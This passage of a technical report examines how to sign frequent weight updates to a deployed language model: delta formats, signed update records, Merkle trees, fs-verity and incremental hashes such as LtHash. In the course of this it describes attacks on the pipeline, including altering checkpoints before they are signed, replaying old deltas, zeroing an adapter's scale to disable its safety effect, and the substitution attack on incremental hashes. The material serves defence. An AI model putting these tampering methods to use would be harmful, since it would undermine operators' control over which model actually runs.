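Signing also doesn't protect against changes made before the signer hashes the files. In a blog post about the tool, Google (2025) promises that users can trust a signed model, provided that the training infrastructure is not compromised. Suppose the trainer writes a new checkpoint to shared storage and an attacker alters a few parameters before the signer reads them. The signer hashes and signs the altered files, and all 100 machines accept them. The attacker needs only write access to the storage, not a key, and gets a new opportunity every 10 minutes. Insiders often have that access, and Gan and Ghodsi cite a reported case in which an intern sabotaged models at ByteDance.

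Spoczynski and Melara's code for saving checkpoints writes the file and then reads it back to compute the digest that it signs, so an attacker who alters the file between those steps gets the altered version signed. If the trainer instead computes the digests from its own memory as it writes, any later change to the files makes verification fail. Even in the insecure version, training continues from the unaltered parameters in the trainer's memory, so the next update replaces the attacker's changes on every machine, unless the trainer has crashed in the meantime and restarted from the altered checkpoint.

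## Signing only the changed parameters

Delta signing hashes only the parameters that an update changes, which cuts hashing time in the example deployment from 70 seconds to about 2. But a signature on a delta is evidence about the running model only if the machine has applied the delta correctly to the correct base.

### Four forms of delta

Suppose an update changes a parameter from 5 (101 in binary) to 4 (100 in binary). The operator can describe the change in four ways.

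| Form | What the delta contains | What the serving machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | the position and the new value, 4 | overwrites the 5 |
| Bitwise difference | the position and a mask, 001 | flips each bit that has a 1 in the mask |
| Additive difference | the position and the difference, −1 | adds −1 to the 5 |
| Adapter | a separate add-on that contributes −1 | keeps the 5 and adds the contribution during inference |

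Replacement is the simplest form of delta. Miahi and Belilovsky use it, as do Hu and colleagues. In the example deployment, the 700 million new values take 1.4 GB, and each also needs a position. Numbering all 70 billion parameters in one sequence would take five bytes per position, but Hu and colleagues number the elements of each tensor separately. They note that no tensor in today's large open models has more than 2^31 elements, so four bytes are enough. The positions then take 2.8 GB, which brings the whole delta to 4.2 GB. Hashing it at the illustrative rate takes 2.1 seconds.

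Compression can roughly halve the size of the delta. Hu and colleagues store the gap between one changed position and the next, which fits in two bytes for most tensors, and estimate that compression shrinks the values to 60–70% of their original size. At 3.2 to 3.4 bytes per change, the example delta would be about 2.3 GB. The signer should hash the compressed file, because it is smaller and a serving machine can then reject a tampered file before decompressing it.

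Bitwise differences compress even better than replacement values. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and Aalto University that sends most changes as bitwise differences, or masks. A small change usually leaves a number's leading bits unchanged, so most of the mask is zeros. In tests with simulated updates to two models, using masks wherever possible made the deltas 38% to 40% smaller than using replacement values throughout.

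The drawback is that applying the same mask twice restores the old value, whereas overwriting a 5 with a 4 twice still leaves a 4. If a transfer is interrupted, the receiver can't determine which masks have been applied. Jiang and colleagues' system therefore resends the whole update as replacement values, which uses over 60% more data.

When an update changes nearly every parameter, the operator can leave out the positions and send a mask for every parameter. *ZipLLM* (2025) stores fine-tuned models this way, as differences from their base model. The saving is much smaller than for sparse updates. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports that masks between successive training checkpoints of a 6.74-billion-parameter model shrank to 38% of their original size at best. At that ratio, each update to the example model would be 53 GB and take 27 seconds to hash.

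### Why addition can miss the target

Copying in the new values or flipping the changed bits with an XOR mask involves no rounding, so either method reproduces the trainer's values exactly if the base is correct. Adding a floating-point difference may not, because the addition rounds its result and the difference may already have lost precision.

Bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Measured in a suitable unit, it can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers from there to 512. Take a parameter close to zero that moves from −200 to 101 units:

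1. The trainer subtracts the old value from the new one and gets 301.
2. It stores the difference in bfloat16, which has no 301, so the delta contains 300.
3. The serving machine adds 300 to −200 and gets 100 instead of 101.

If the unit is 1/16,777,216, the parameter has moved by about 0.000018, or six of the typical training steps described earlier, so this error could occur within a single update. Most parameters wouldn't be affected, because the subtraction is exact when the old and new values have the same sign and neither is more than twice the other. But even one wrong parameter changes the model's digest.

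Storing the difference in four bytes would preserve the 301, but the result would then depend on the serving machine's settings. A machine that converts the delta to bfloat16 before adding still gets 100, while one that adds in four-byte precision gets 101. Depending on their settings, some processors can also round extremely small numbers to zero to save time. Two machines could therefore verify the same signature, apply the same delta and end up with different models.

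Such errors also persist, and Miahi and Belilovsky point out that they can build up over a long chain of additive deltas. With replacement values, a wrong parameter lasts only until the next update that overwrites it. According to *AReaL-DTE*, an RL system called ROSE still sends additive differences. That may be acceptable if nobody needs to verify a digest, but it is poorly suited to signing. An operator who wants compact differences can subtract the bit patterns as integers, as *ULPack* (2026) does, because integer arithmetic is exact.

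Even the exact forms can fail if the trainer detects changes by comparing numerical values. Floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero, which an ordinary comparison treats as equal. If a parameter changes from one to the other, the trainer will leave it out of the delta. The model will behave almost identically, but its digest will be wrong. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the stored bits.

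Serving software may also rearrange or convert the parameters as it loads them. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the software multiplies a value by 1.5, so the mask computed from the original values flips the wrong bits. Their system sends replacement values for such parameters, which make up less than 4% of the data in the two models they examined. For signing, the trainer and the serving machines also need to agree on a standard parameter order and format for computing digests, however they arrange the parameters internally.

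### The signed record

The operator signs a short record describing the delta and where it belongs. For the second update of the four-parameter model, which changes (5, 2, 8, 1) to (4, 2, 8, 1), the record would contain five fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base digest | digest of (5, 2, 8, 1) |
| Delta digest | digest of "first parameter: 4" |
| Sequence number | 2 |
| Method of application | replace |
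| Result digest | digest of (4, 2, 8, 1) |

The record is little more than 100 bytes with SHA-256. A serving machine checks the signature, then compares the base digest with the digest it recorded for its current state and confirms that the sequence number is the next one. It hashes the delta, compares the result with the digest in the record, and applies the delta by the stated method. Finally, it hashes the resulting model and checks that digest against the record too.

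Without the base digest, a machine that missed an update can apply the next one to the wrong state. If the updates contain replacement values, the machine would end up with a mixture of old and new parameters. If they contain masks, it can end up with values that no version contained. For example, if a parameter goes from 5 to 4 and then to 6, the two masks are 001 and 010. A machine that misses the first mask and applies the second to 5 gets 7.

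Sequence numbers alone would catch a missed update but not a fork. Suppose the trainer crashes after publishing state 8, restarts from state 7 and produces a different state 8. Two histories now have the same numbering, and only the base digest shows which one a ninth delta continues.

Without the delta digest, the signature doesn't cover the changes, so an attacker could substitute others and keep the genuine record. The machine would still detect the substitution from the result digest, but only after applying the attacker's data and hashing 140 GB. If it updates its parameters in place, it would also have overwritten its good copy by then. With the delta digest, the machine can reject the file after 2.1 seconds, before changing its model.

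The sequence number prevents an attacker from replaying an old delta after a model returns to an earlier state. Suppose state 8 gives dangerous answers, so the operator publishes a ninth delta that restores state 7. The machines now hold a state with the same digest as state 7, and an attacker can send them the eighth delta again. Its signature is valid and its base matches the one named in its record, so without sequence numbers the machines would return to state 8. With them, a machine that has accepted number 9 will refuse number 8.

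The same delta can produce different models depending on how it is applied. If the current value is 5, the entry "first parameter: 4" gives 4 as a replacement, 9 as an addition and 1 as an XOR mask. If the signature doesn't cover the method of application, an attacker can change the resulting model by relabelling a genuine delta. The method field should also specify the number format and, for additive deltas, the precision of the addition.

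### The result digest

Removing the last field causes the most difficulty, because it is also the one that is slow to compute. To compute an ordinary digest of the resulting model, the signer and every serving machine must each read all 140 GB. That takes 70 seconds, as in full re-signing, plus 2.1 seconds for the delta. The operator still saves network traffic, but could also do so with full re-signing.

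In Miahi and Belilovsky's system, serving machines hash the complete model after each delta. If the digest is wrong, they discard the state and start again from a full copy. The paper lists 0.8 seconds for this check on a 14 GB model, or 17.5 GB/s. That seems too fast for the method it describes, a single SHA-256 digest over all the tensors in order, because a computer can't divide that calculation among several cores. At the single-core speed in eBASH's measurements, the check would take about seven seconds, which is still acceptable with an update every six minutes.

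Without a result digest, the verifier can only infer that the current state is correct by assuming that the original model was correct, each delta was genuine, and the software applied each one properly. The signatures support only the claim that the deltas were genuine. The rest depends on the serving machine's software, memory and storage.

Loading software can corrupt a model even when every signature is valid. Hu and colleagues' system spreads each delta over a full-sized tensor and marks the unchanged positions with "not a number" (NaN) values. Some loading software replaces NaNs with zeros as a precaution. If it did this before the system separated the real changes from the markers, it could set 99% of a tensor to zero. Jiang and colleagues use the same marker for replacement values and check the loading software in advance for steps that would erase it.

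Jiang and colleagues' system checks a digest of each compressed file and can then confirm that the machine wrote the intended bits. It has no digest of the resulting model and doesn't check the parameters that the update left alone, so it would miss a fault or an attack that altered one of them. In all the speed tests, the updated models matched complete transfers bit for bit, which is good evidence that careful software applies deltas correctly. But they assume that no component acts maliciously and that the communication channels are trusted or authenticated. Their file digests are only 128 bits long, so finding two files with the same digest would take around 2^64 attempts, compared with 2^128 for SHA-256. An operator who wanted to sign these digests should use longer ones.

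A signer that leaves out the result digest and never hashes the complete model has no digest of the next delta's base. It can instead identify the base by the digest of the previous signed record. The records then form a chain back to a fully hashed state. A machine can follow this chain to determine which state it should have, but it can't verify from the chain that it does.

A compromise is to include a result digest in every sixth record, which is once an hour in the example deployment. Each machine would then spend about 83 seconds an hour on hashing instead of 433, but a wrong parameter could remain in use for up to an hour before a check exposed it.

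Memory is another constraint, because a machine that updates its only copy in place can't keep serving the old state while it checks the new one. It must either stop serving for 70 of every 600 seconds, almost 12% of the time, or use unverified parameters. Keeping a second copy avoids the interruption but takes another 140 GB. Some hash constructions, including one that Facebook adopted for distributing updates, avoid most of this overhead by computing the new digest from the old one and the changes.

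### Catching up

A machine that missed *m* updates needs *m* deltas and has to check *m* signatures. The checks take very little time, but the total data grows with each missed update. At 4.2 GB per delta, 33 missed updates come to 138.6 GB, and a 34th takes the total past the 140 GB of a complete model. The table also shows the totals at 3.2 bytes per change, the smaller of the two compressed sizes.

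| Missed updates | Time absent | Uncompressed deltas | Compressed deltas | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 4.2 GB | 2.2 GB | 140 GB |
| 6 | 1 hour | 25 GB | 13 GB | 140 GB |
| 33 | 5.5 hours | 139 GB | 74 GB | 140 GB |
| 34 | 5 hours 40 minutes | 143 GB | 76 GB | 140 GB |
| 63 | 10.5 hours | 265 GB | 141 GB | 140 GB |
| 144 | 1 day | 605 GB | 323 GB | 140 GB |

Hashing has the same break-even point, because the machine hashes what it receives. If the records include result digests, the machine needs to hash the complete model only once, after the last delta. A correct final digest proves that the final state is right, so the machine doesn't need to check the intermediate states. Miahi and Belilovsky's protocol checks every one, which would take 630 seconds for nine missed updates to the example model, longer than the interval between updates.

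The table assumes that a full copy of the latest state is available. Publishing one after every update would mean uploading 20 TB a day, so an operator would more likely publish full copies at intervals. A returning machine would then download the latest full copy and the deltas issued since. This saves data only if the full copy replaces at least 34 uncompressed deltas.

Miahi and Belilovsky publish a full copy every 50 updates. For their 14 GB model, the 49 deltas between full copies total only 5.3 GB. In the example deployment, 49 deltas would total 206 GB, more than the model itself, so the operator would want full copies more often. Their protocol is also wasteful after short absences, because a machine that has missed more than one update always starts from a full copy. In their timings, recovery with a full copy and nine deltas takes 315 seconds, including 280 to download the full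 copy. A machine that was nine updates behind could have applied the same deltas to its existing state in about 35 seconds.

Merging deltas would reduce the data further, because a merged delta needs only the latest value for each position. If less than 3% of the example model's values differed after 32 updates, as Miahi and Belilovsky measured over 32 training steps, a merged delta would be under 12.6 GB, compared with 134 GB for the separate deltas. The operator could sign hourly and daily merged deltas. If the latest record has a result digest, even an untrusted cache could merge the deltas, because the final check would expose any error.

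Delta signing also requires someone to keep every delta that a returning machine might need. If one is missing, any machine that hasn't yet applied it needs a full copy to continue. Miahi and Belilovsky keep the latest 100 deltas, which would cover almost 17 hours of the example deployment. The signed records are small enough to keep indefinitely. A year's worth, including signatures, would take up around 10 MB. An auditor could use them to verify the order and digests of all 52,560 states, but not to reconstruct the parameters.

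### Binding an adapter to its base

With an adapter, the operator signs the frozen base model once and then signs each new adapter in full. Hu and colleagues send adapters whole because nearly all of an adapter's values change at every step. An adapter with 0.4% as many parameters as the example model would be 0.56 GB and take 0.3 seconds to hash. A machine that has been offline for a day needs only the latest adapter, since each one applies directly to the frozen base.

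Valid signatures on a base model and an adapter don't show that the adapter was trained for that base. Suppose an operator has two versions of a base model and trains an adapter that makes the first refuse dangerous requests. If both versions have tensors of the same shape, the adapter will load into the second without an error, but it may not have the same effect. The operator therefore has to sign a record that contains the digests of both the base and the adapter.

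The record also needs to state how strongly the adapter acts. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the change to a parameter matrix is *sBA*, where *B* and *A* are the adapter's two thin matrices and *s* is a scale. Doubling *s* doubles this change without altering any trained parameter. If *s* is stored in an unsigned configuration file, an attacker can switch the adapter off by setting *s* to zero. Binding one adapter to one base also doesn't establish which adapters are safe to use together, and attackers can exploit this gap.

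Merging the adapter into the base creates a different model, partly because of rounding. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* reports that merging one adapter into bfloat16 parameters lost about two thirds of the change, measured by overall magnitude. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 trained checkpoints and found that only three pairs were equivalent. Equivalent versions had to give the same answer to at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and score within two percentage points of each other on three measures.

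Merging an adapter at higher precision reduces the error but doesn't reproduce the original computation. *Sol-H3* (2026) measured how far a video model's predictions differed from those of the original version, which kept its adapter separate. The error was 35% after merging into bfloat16 parameters and 6% after merging into four-byte parameters. It was also 6% when the adapter stayed separate but ran at four-byte precision.

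The record should state whether the machine merges the adapter and at what precision it calculates. A merged model needs its own digest, and test results for the unmerged version shouldn't carry over to it. The digest may also vary between machines, because each entry in the product of the adapter's two thin matrices is a sum, and different GPU software can add the terms in a different order and round differently. It is safer for the operator to merge once, centrally, and distribute the result as replacement values.

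### Two proposed formats

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops signed records of where digital files came from, mainly for photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these records to models. The record for a fine-tuned model or an adapter lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. When an adapter and its base model produce an output together, the output's record can list the adapter as the model or treat the pair as an ensemble, but the guidance doesn't yet define how to represent ensembles.

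C2PA recommends treating each checkpoint as a complete model that lists the previous checkpoint and its training data as ingredients. This is full re-signing with a link to the previous checkpoint. The link records ancestry but contains no machine-readable instructions for turning one checkpoint into the next. In the example deployment, the operator would have to hash 140 GB and identify a new training dataset every 10 minutes.

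Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each of the model's outputs. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires on 2 October 2026. Its record for model parameters contains a digest of the whole model or, for large models, the root of a Merkle tree with one digest per layer. The record also has a version label and a link to the training data, but no field for the previous version. The draft mentions fine-tuning but defines no record for it and no format for deltas or adapters.

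Sharif's record for quantized models is closer to what delta signing requires. It lists the original model, the quantized model, the method and the software that did the conversion, with a digest for everything except the method. An operator could adapt it for updates by adding a delta digest and a sequence number. However, a separate deployment record ties the output-signing key to the digest of the parameters in use, so the example operator would also need at least 144 new deployment records a day.

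The table compares these formats and the two update systems with the five-field record.

| Source | Base | Delta digest | Order | Method | Result digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | step number | signed | step number | always replacement | whole model |
| Jiang and colleagues | version number | unsigned | version and attempt identifiers | stated for each tensor | none; optional check of written values |
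| C2PA, successive checkpoints | previous checkpoint | none | follows from the links | none | whole checkpoint |
| Sharif, model parameters | none | none | version label and timestamp | none | whole model or root over its layers |
| Sharif, quantized model | digest of the original | none | timestamp | quantization method and tool | quantized file |

None of them has all five fields in signed form, so an operator that adopts delta signing has to define its own record. The operator can still use existing signing software, because Sigstore's tool signs in-toto statements, which allow custom contents.

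## Updating a whole-model digest without rereading the model

The result digest is the slow field to compute in a delta record, because an ordinary hash function must read the whole model to produce it. Facebook had the same problem with a large database. A central distributor sent each change to some subscribers, which passed it on to others, so subscribers received data from machines they had no reason to trust. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* compares two ways to protect the changes.

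Signing each change corresponds to delta signing. To check its whole copy later, a subscriber needs the signature on every change since the original version. Signing the database corresponds to full re-signing. This requires only one signature, but the distributor and every subscriber must read all the data.

Facebook wanted a single signature over the complete data that could be updated with an amount of computation that depended only on the size of the change. A model's operator can sometimes get close to that by keeping the digests of unchanged files or chunks. Facebook used a special kind of hash function, which suits a database better than it suits most model updates.

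### Keeping the digests of unchanged files

A manifest already has a separate digest for each file, so the signer can carry over those that still apply:

1. The trainer lists the files it has changed since the last signature.
2. The signer hashes those files.
3. It copies the digests of all other files from the previous manifest.
4. It signs the new manifest.

The signer needs to store only the previous manifest as extra data, and the hashing time depends on the total size of the changed files. Suppose the example model consists of 30 files of about 4.7 GB each. If an update changes one of them, hashing takes 2.3 seconds. If it changes only the configuration file, hashing takes almost no time. A scattered update changes all 30 files, so hashing takes 70 seconds, as long as it does for the whole model.

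Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* has no documented option for reusing digests. The interface accepts a list of files to hash, so an operator could write a short program that merges those files' digests into the old manifest. Sigstore mentions hashing individual tensors as a possible future feature. That would help when an update changes only a few layers, but it would help little with RL updates, since Hu and colleagues found changes in about 95% of tensors.

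The method depends on an accurate list. Suppose an update changes files A and B, but the trainer lists only A. The signer produces a manifest with the new digest of A and the old digest of B, and its signature is valid. The consequences depend on how the serving machines verify it:

- *They hash everything.* Sigstore's *model_signing* describes this method. The digest of B doesn't match, so all 100 machines reject a genuine update.
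- *They fetch only the files whose digests have changed.* They combine the new A with the old B. Everything matches the manifest, but the trainer never produced that state.
- *They fetch both files but hash only A.* The new B enters service unchecked.

Only the first group of machines detects the mistake. File sizes and modification times can't replace the list, because changing a parameter leaves the file the same size and software can set the modification time to anything. The program that writes the files should keep the list.

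Carrying over digests also helps detect tampering in the signer's storage. If an attacker alters an unlisted file there, the signer still copies the digest of the genuine version, so any machine that hashes every file will reject the altered one. Under full re-signing, the signer would hash the altered file and sign the result.

### A Merkle tree over chunks

Rehashing a file of several gigabytes is wasteful when only a small part of it has changed, so the signer can instead cut the model into chunks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) and build a Merkle tree over them. The example model has about 133,500 chunks and a tree 18 levels deep. When one parameter changes, the signer hashes the chunk that contains it and then recomputes the 18 digests between that chunk and the root, which takes about half a millisecond at the illustrative rate. The signer has to store the tree, which takes up 8.5 MB.

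The signed record should contain the model's size and the chunk size as well as the root. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page explains that a root alone is ambiguous, because a small file made up of the digests from the top of a large file's tree can have the same root as the large file.

Scattered changes remove most of the saving. If each parameter changes independently with probability *p*, a chunk of *n* parameters remains unchanged with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected share of chunks that the signer must hash again is therefore

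1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 1 MiB chunk holds 524,288 parameters, so an update that changes 1% of them changes about 5,200 in every chunk. A 4 KiB (4,096-byte) chunk holds only 2,048 parameters, but even at that size, the expected number of chunks left unchanged by a 1% update is 0.04 out of the model's 34 million.

The table gives the calculated share of chunks to hash again, along with the size of the stored tree.

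| Parameters changed | 4 KiB chunks | 64 KiB chunks | 1 MiB chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (700 million) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% (7 million) | 18.5% | 96.2% | 100% |
| 0.0001% (70,000) | 0.2% | 3.2% | 40.8% |
| Size of stored tree | 2.2 GB | 137 MB | 8.5 MB |

Even tiny chunks save little hashing on the 1% update. With 64-byte chunks, which hold 32 parameters each, only 27.5% of the chunks would change, but the tree would be as large as the model, and nearly half of its digests would need recomputing. The signer would have to hash about 131 GB in total instead of 140 GB.

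When 0.01% of the weights change, a hash tree over 4 KiB chunks reduces hashing time to 13.5 seconds, a fifth of the time for the whole model. The signer hashes about 27 GB, including the tree's own digests, which still takes several hundred times as long as hashing the 42 MB delta. Real changes may cluster more than the formula assumes, which would reduce the number of chunks to hash.

A tree works best when an update is confined to a small part of the model. Suppose the example model has 80 layers of equal size and an update changes only one of them. That layer is 1.75 GB, or about 1,670 of the 1 MiB chunks. The signer can hash it in 0.9 seconds, and the signature still covers all 140 GB.

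The saving is larger for a recommender system. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, 100,000 embedding rows of 4 KB change in a minute. If the model is 4 TB and each row fills one 4 KiB chunk, the signer needs about 0.3 seconds to hash the changed rows and update the tree. Hashing the whole model would take 33 minutes, so full re-signing could not keep up with an update every minute. However, the tree takes up about 63 GB.

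A layer can also serve as the unit of hashing. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to produce a digest for the whole model alone or to add one for each layer, partly for fine-tuning, in which some layers stay frozen. The extra digests lengthen the signed record, and signing took 10.7 milliseconds for a model with 38 layers and 38.4 milliseconds for one with 932, compared with about nine milliseconds for a single digest. Gan and Ghodsi timed the hashing of complete models, not of successive updates, so the saving from reusing layer digests is an estimate.

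Fixed-size chunks suit parameters because an update normally replaces values in place. If an update inserted data near the start of a file, it would shift all the later data and change every chunk after that point. *XET* (2025), an IETF Internet-Draft, describes a storage system with variable-sized chunks whose boundaries depend on the data, so most chunks survive such a shift. According to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, the platform identifies each chunk's contents by hashing them with a BLAKE3-based function. These digests help avoid storing duplicate chunks, but an operator would still need a signature to prove a model's origin.

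### Checking chunks as the machine reads them

A Merkle tree also lets a verifier check one chunk without hashing the others. Linux uses this in fs-verity, a feature that protects individual files. The kernel builds a tree over a file's blocks, usually 4,096 bytes each, and stores it with the file. Each block of the tree holds up to 128 digests, so the tree adds about 1/127 to the file's size, or 1.1 GB for the example model.

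From then on, the kernel checks each block as it reads it from storage, and the read fails if the block doesn't match. Each check works up the tree of digests towards the root and stops at the first digest the kernel has already verified, so reading a file from beginning to end is fast, while jumping around in it is slower. Before using the file, trusted software gets the file's digest from the kernel and checks the signature on it. This takes the same short time for any file size.

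The Linux kernel documentation gives Android app packages as an example of files that benefit from being checked as they are read, because a phone may never read most of the translations and other resources in them. A recommender system is similar if it leaves its embedding tables in storage and reads only the rows it needs. A language model that uses all its parameters for every answer still requires the machine to read and hash all 140 GB, but the machine avoids a second pass because the kernel checks the data as it loads.

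A machine that starts serving before it has read the whole model uses only genuine blocks, but it may find a damaged one while answering a request. Servers that normally load parameters straight from storage into GPU memory may also be unable to do so with fs-verity, which doesn't support direct reads that bypass the operating system's cache. The kernel falls back to ordinary reads instead.

fs-verity is a poor fit for frequent updates because it makes the file read-only. Its developers decided against supporting writes, which would require rebuilding the tree each time and keeping it consistent with the data if the machine crashed. The related dm-verity, which protects whole storage devices, is also read-only. To install an update with fs-verity, a serving machine has to write a new file and have the kernel build its tree. The kernel doesn't accept a tree built elsewhere, so each machine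 would take 70 seconds to hash a single 140 GB file after every update.

Storing each layer in its own file would limit this work to the layers that changed. The operator would then need a signed manifest of the files' digests, because fs-verity's built-in signature check doesn't prevent an attacker from swapping one signed file for another.

### Hash functions with an update rule

Updating a SHA-256 digest requires reprocessing the data from the point of the change onward. In *Incremental Cryptography*, Bellare, Goldreich and Goldwasser (1994) looked for signatures that a signer could update in time that depended on the change, not the message length. They pointed out that an existing hash function made such updates possible.

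The function divides the data into *n* blocks and treats each block as a number. Each position *i* has its own public number, *g*ᵢ. To hash blocks *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, the signer raises each public number to a power given by the block and multiplies the results:

H(M) = *g*₁^(M₁+1) × *g*₂^(M₂+1) × … × *g*ₙ^(Mₙ+1)

The signer does all the multiplication in a finite group, for instance by keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. To replace block *j* with a new value *m*, it removes the old factor and puts in the new one:

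new digest = old digest × *g*ⱼ^−(Mⱼ+1) × *g*ⱼ^(m+1)

Suppose the public numbers for the four-parameter model are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and all remainders are after division by 23. The digest of (5, 2, 7, 1) is the remainder of 2^6 × 3^3 × 4^8 × 6^2, which is 6. The first update changes the third parameter from 7 to 8, so the signer multiplies the digest by 4^−8 × 4^9, which equals 4. This gives 24, whose remainder is 1. Hashing (5, 2, 8, 1) from the beginning also gives 1.

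Anyone could find two models with the same digest when the numbers are this small. Bellare and colleagues proved that, with large numbers, finding such a pair is about as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find an exponent given a number and the result of raising it to that exponent. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible in suitably chosen groups.

The update needs only two exponentiations per changed block, but they are slow. Bellare and colleagues estimated that hashing takes one multiplication per bit of data, and they used 512-bit blocks as an illustration. The example model has 1.12 trillion bits, so at an assumed 10 million multiplications per second, the first digest would take 31 hours. A scattered 1% update would change 27.5% of the blocks and take about 17 hours. A modern version would also need larger numbers for security, which would make each multiplication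 slower.

### The substitution attack

The update rule uses the old value of the block, which the signer normally reads from storage. Bellare and colleagues proved their signature scheme secure assuming nobody has tampered with the stored copy, and they call this guarantee basic security. They then showed how an attacker can break the scheme when that assumption is false.

In the small example, the model is now (5, 2, 8, 1) and its digest is 1. The next update changes the first parameter from 5 to 4. Before the signer applies the update, an attacker changes the stored 5 to 3.

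1. The signer reads the 3 and removes it from the digest by multiplying by 2^−4.
2. It puts in the new value, 4, by multiplying by 2^5. Together, the two steps double the digest, from 1 to 2.
3. It signs the digest 2.

The correct digest of the intended state, (4, 2, 8, 1), is 12. The signed digest belongs to (6, 2, 8, 1), because the signer removed a 3 from a digest that contained a 5, leaving a surplus of 2. Machines with the intended state will reject the signed digest, while the attacker has a valid signature on a state nobody approved.

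If an attacker replaces a stored value A with B before the signer changes it to C, the signature covers A − B + C. An attacker who can predict C can therefore choose B to get a particular result. The attack requires write access to the signer's stored parameters, but not the private key or a hash collision. The signer could prevent it by verifying the whole stored model before each update, but that would take as long as hashing the model again.

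Keeping the old digest somewhere safe doesn't help either. Fischlin (1997), in *Incremental Cryptography and Memory Checkers*, notes that the 1994 scheme fails even against attackers who can alter the data but not the stored signature. Fischlin proposed a scheme that withstands these attackers, but it produces authentication codes instead of signatures. Checking a code requires the same secret key as making one, so any of the 100 serving machines could forge an update for the others.

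Fischlin also proved that a scheme that detects altered data before an update must produce signatures roughly proportional in length to the data. A Merkle tree likewise grows with the model, because it stores a digest of every chunk, but with 1 MiB chunks it is only 0.006% of the model's size. Before replacing a chunk, the signer can hash the old version and check its path against the last signed root. This check exposes the substitution and raises the time to change one chunk from half a millisecond to about one millisecond.

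Bellare and colleagues published schemes with stronger protection in 1995, but one of them contained a mistake. Bellare, Goldreich and Goldwasser's *Incremental Cryptography* web page reports that in 2018 Damien Vergnaud and Louiza Khati found a way to forge signatures by using the same random value in several blocks. The page describes a fix, but a mistake that took 23 years to surface is a reason to prefer a plain Merkle tree, whose security follows directly from that of an ordinary hash function.

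### LtHash

Later incremental hash functions are much faster because they do most of the computation with an ordinary hash function. In *A new paradigm for collision-free hashing*, Bellare and Micciancio proposed hashing each block separately and combining the results with a simple operation. One of their functions multiplies the block digests and another adds them. The security of a third, LtHash, depends on the difficulty of approximating the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

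Facebook adopted LtHash for a system that distributes configuration data. Its announcement gives the example of a database with three rows, "apple", "orange" and "banana". The distributor hashes each row together with its number and adds the results:

LtHash(D) = LtHash(1, apple) + LtHash(2, orange) + LtHash(3, banana)

If the second row changes to "peach", the distributor subtracts one term and adds another:

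LtHash(D*) = LtHash(D) − LtHash(2, orange) + LtHash(2, peach)

The row numbers are necessary because the order of addition doesn't affect a sum. Without them, swapping "apple" and "banana" in the database wouldn't change the digest.

Each LtHash output consists of 1,024 16-bit numbers, or 2 KB. To add two outputs, the computer adds the numbers in matching positions and discards any carry beyond 16 bits. The distributor signs the total. A subscriber that missed several changes can apply them all, adjust its digest and check only the latest signature.

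The output is 64 times as long as a SHA-256 digest because changes to a sum can cancel out. If one altered row raises a number in the total by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the total stays the same. An attacker who can vary thousands of rows has many combinations to try, so the digest has 1,024 numbers, and a forgery is unlikely to match them all. Gan and Ghodsi's GPU version shortens the output to 64 bytes, or 32 numbers. They report speed-ups of 5 to 500 times over a CPU but don't estimate how hard the shorter digest is to forge, so an operator shouldn't assume that it is as secure as Facebook's.

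Facebook preferred LtHash to a Merkle tree because subscribers would have to keep the whole tree in memory to get fast updates. The tree has one leaf per row, so it grows with the database, whereas the LtHash total is always 2 KB. This argument is weaker for a model, where the tree takes only 8.5 MB with 1 MiB chunks.

LtHash also requires a lot of computation for each element, the piece of data that it hashes separately. Treating each parameter as an element would let the signer skip unchanged parameters in a scattered update, but LtHash would generate 2,048 bytes of output for each two-byte parameter. In the example deployment, the signer would have to subtract 700 million old elements and add 700 million new ones, generating 2.9 TB of hash output. If the computer can read input and generate output at a combined 2 GB/s, this takes 24 minutes, or 20 times as long as hashing the whole model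 with an ordinary function.

With larger elements, the computation for each one covers more parameters, but an update changes a larger share of the elements. The table shows calculated times under the same assumption. For comparison, an ordinary hash of the whole model takes 70 seconds.

| Element | Update of 1%, scattered | Update of 0.01%, scattered | First digest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
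| One parameter (2 bytes) | 24 minutes | 14 seconds | 20 hours |
| 64 bytes | 21 minutes | 15 seconds | 38 minutes |
| 4 KiB | 3.5 minutes | 39 seconds | 1.8 minutes |
| 1 MiB | 2.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 70 seconds |

No element size makes LtHash worthwhile for a scattered 1% update. Even with very large elements, the signer has to hash both the old and the new version of nearly everything, which takes twice as long as hashing the new model once. Storing the old versions' outputs would avoid hashing them again, but the update would still take about as long as an ordinary hash of the whole model. For a scattered 0.01% update, LtHash with small elements takes about as long as a Merkle tree over 4 KiB chunks and needs far less storage. However, a machine that receives a full copy of the model has to compute the first digest itself, which takes at least 38 minutes with elements that small.

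LtHash works better when an update changes only part of the model. If each element is a 4 KB embedding row, hashing Liu and colleagues' 100,000 changed rows involves about 1.2 GB of input and output and takes 0.6 seconds. A tree would take half as long, but it would occupy 63 GB on each machine, which LtHash avoids.

The signer still needs genuine old values. If an attacker changes a stored row from "orange" to "grape" before the update to "peach", the signer subtracts the wrong term. Unlike with A − B + C, no simple formula gives a database that matches the resulting total, so every subscriber will probably reject the update. Bellare and colleagues didn't know whether their attack extended to every scheme that signs an incremental hash, so a signer using LtHash should still protect its stored data.

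### Updating a digest does not recheck old data

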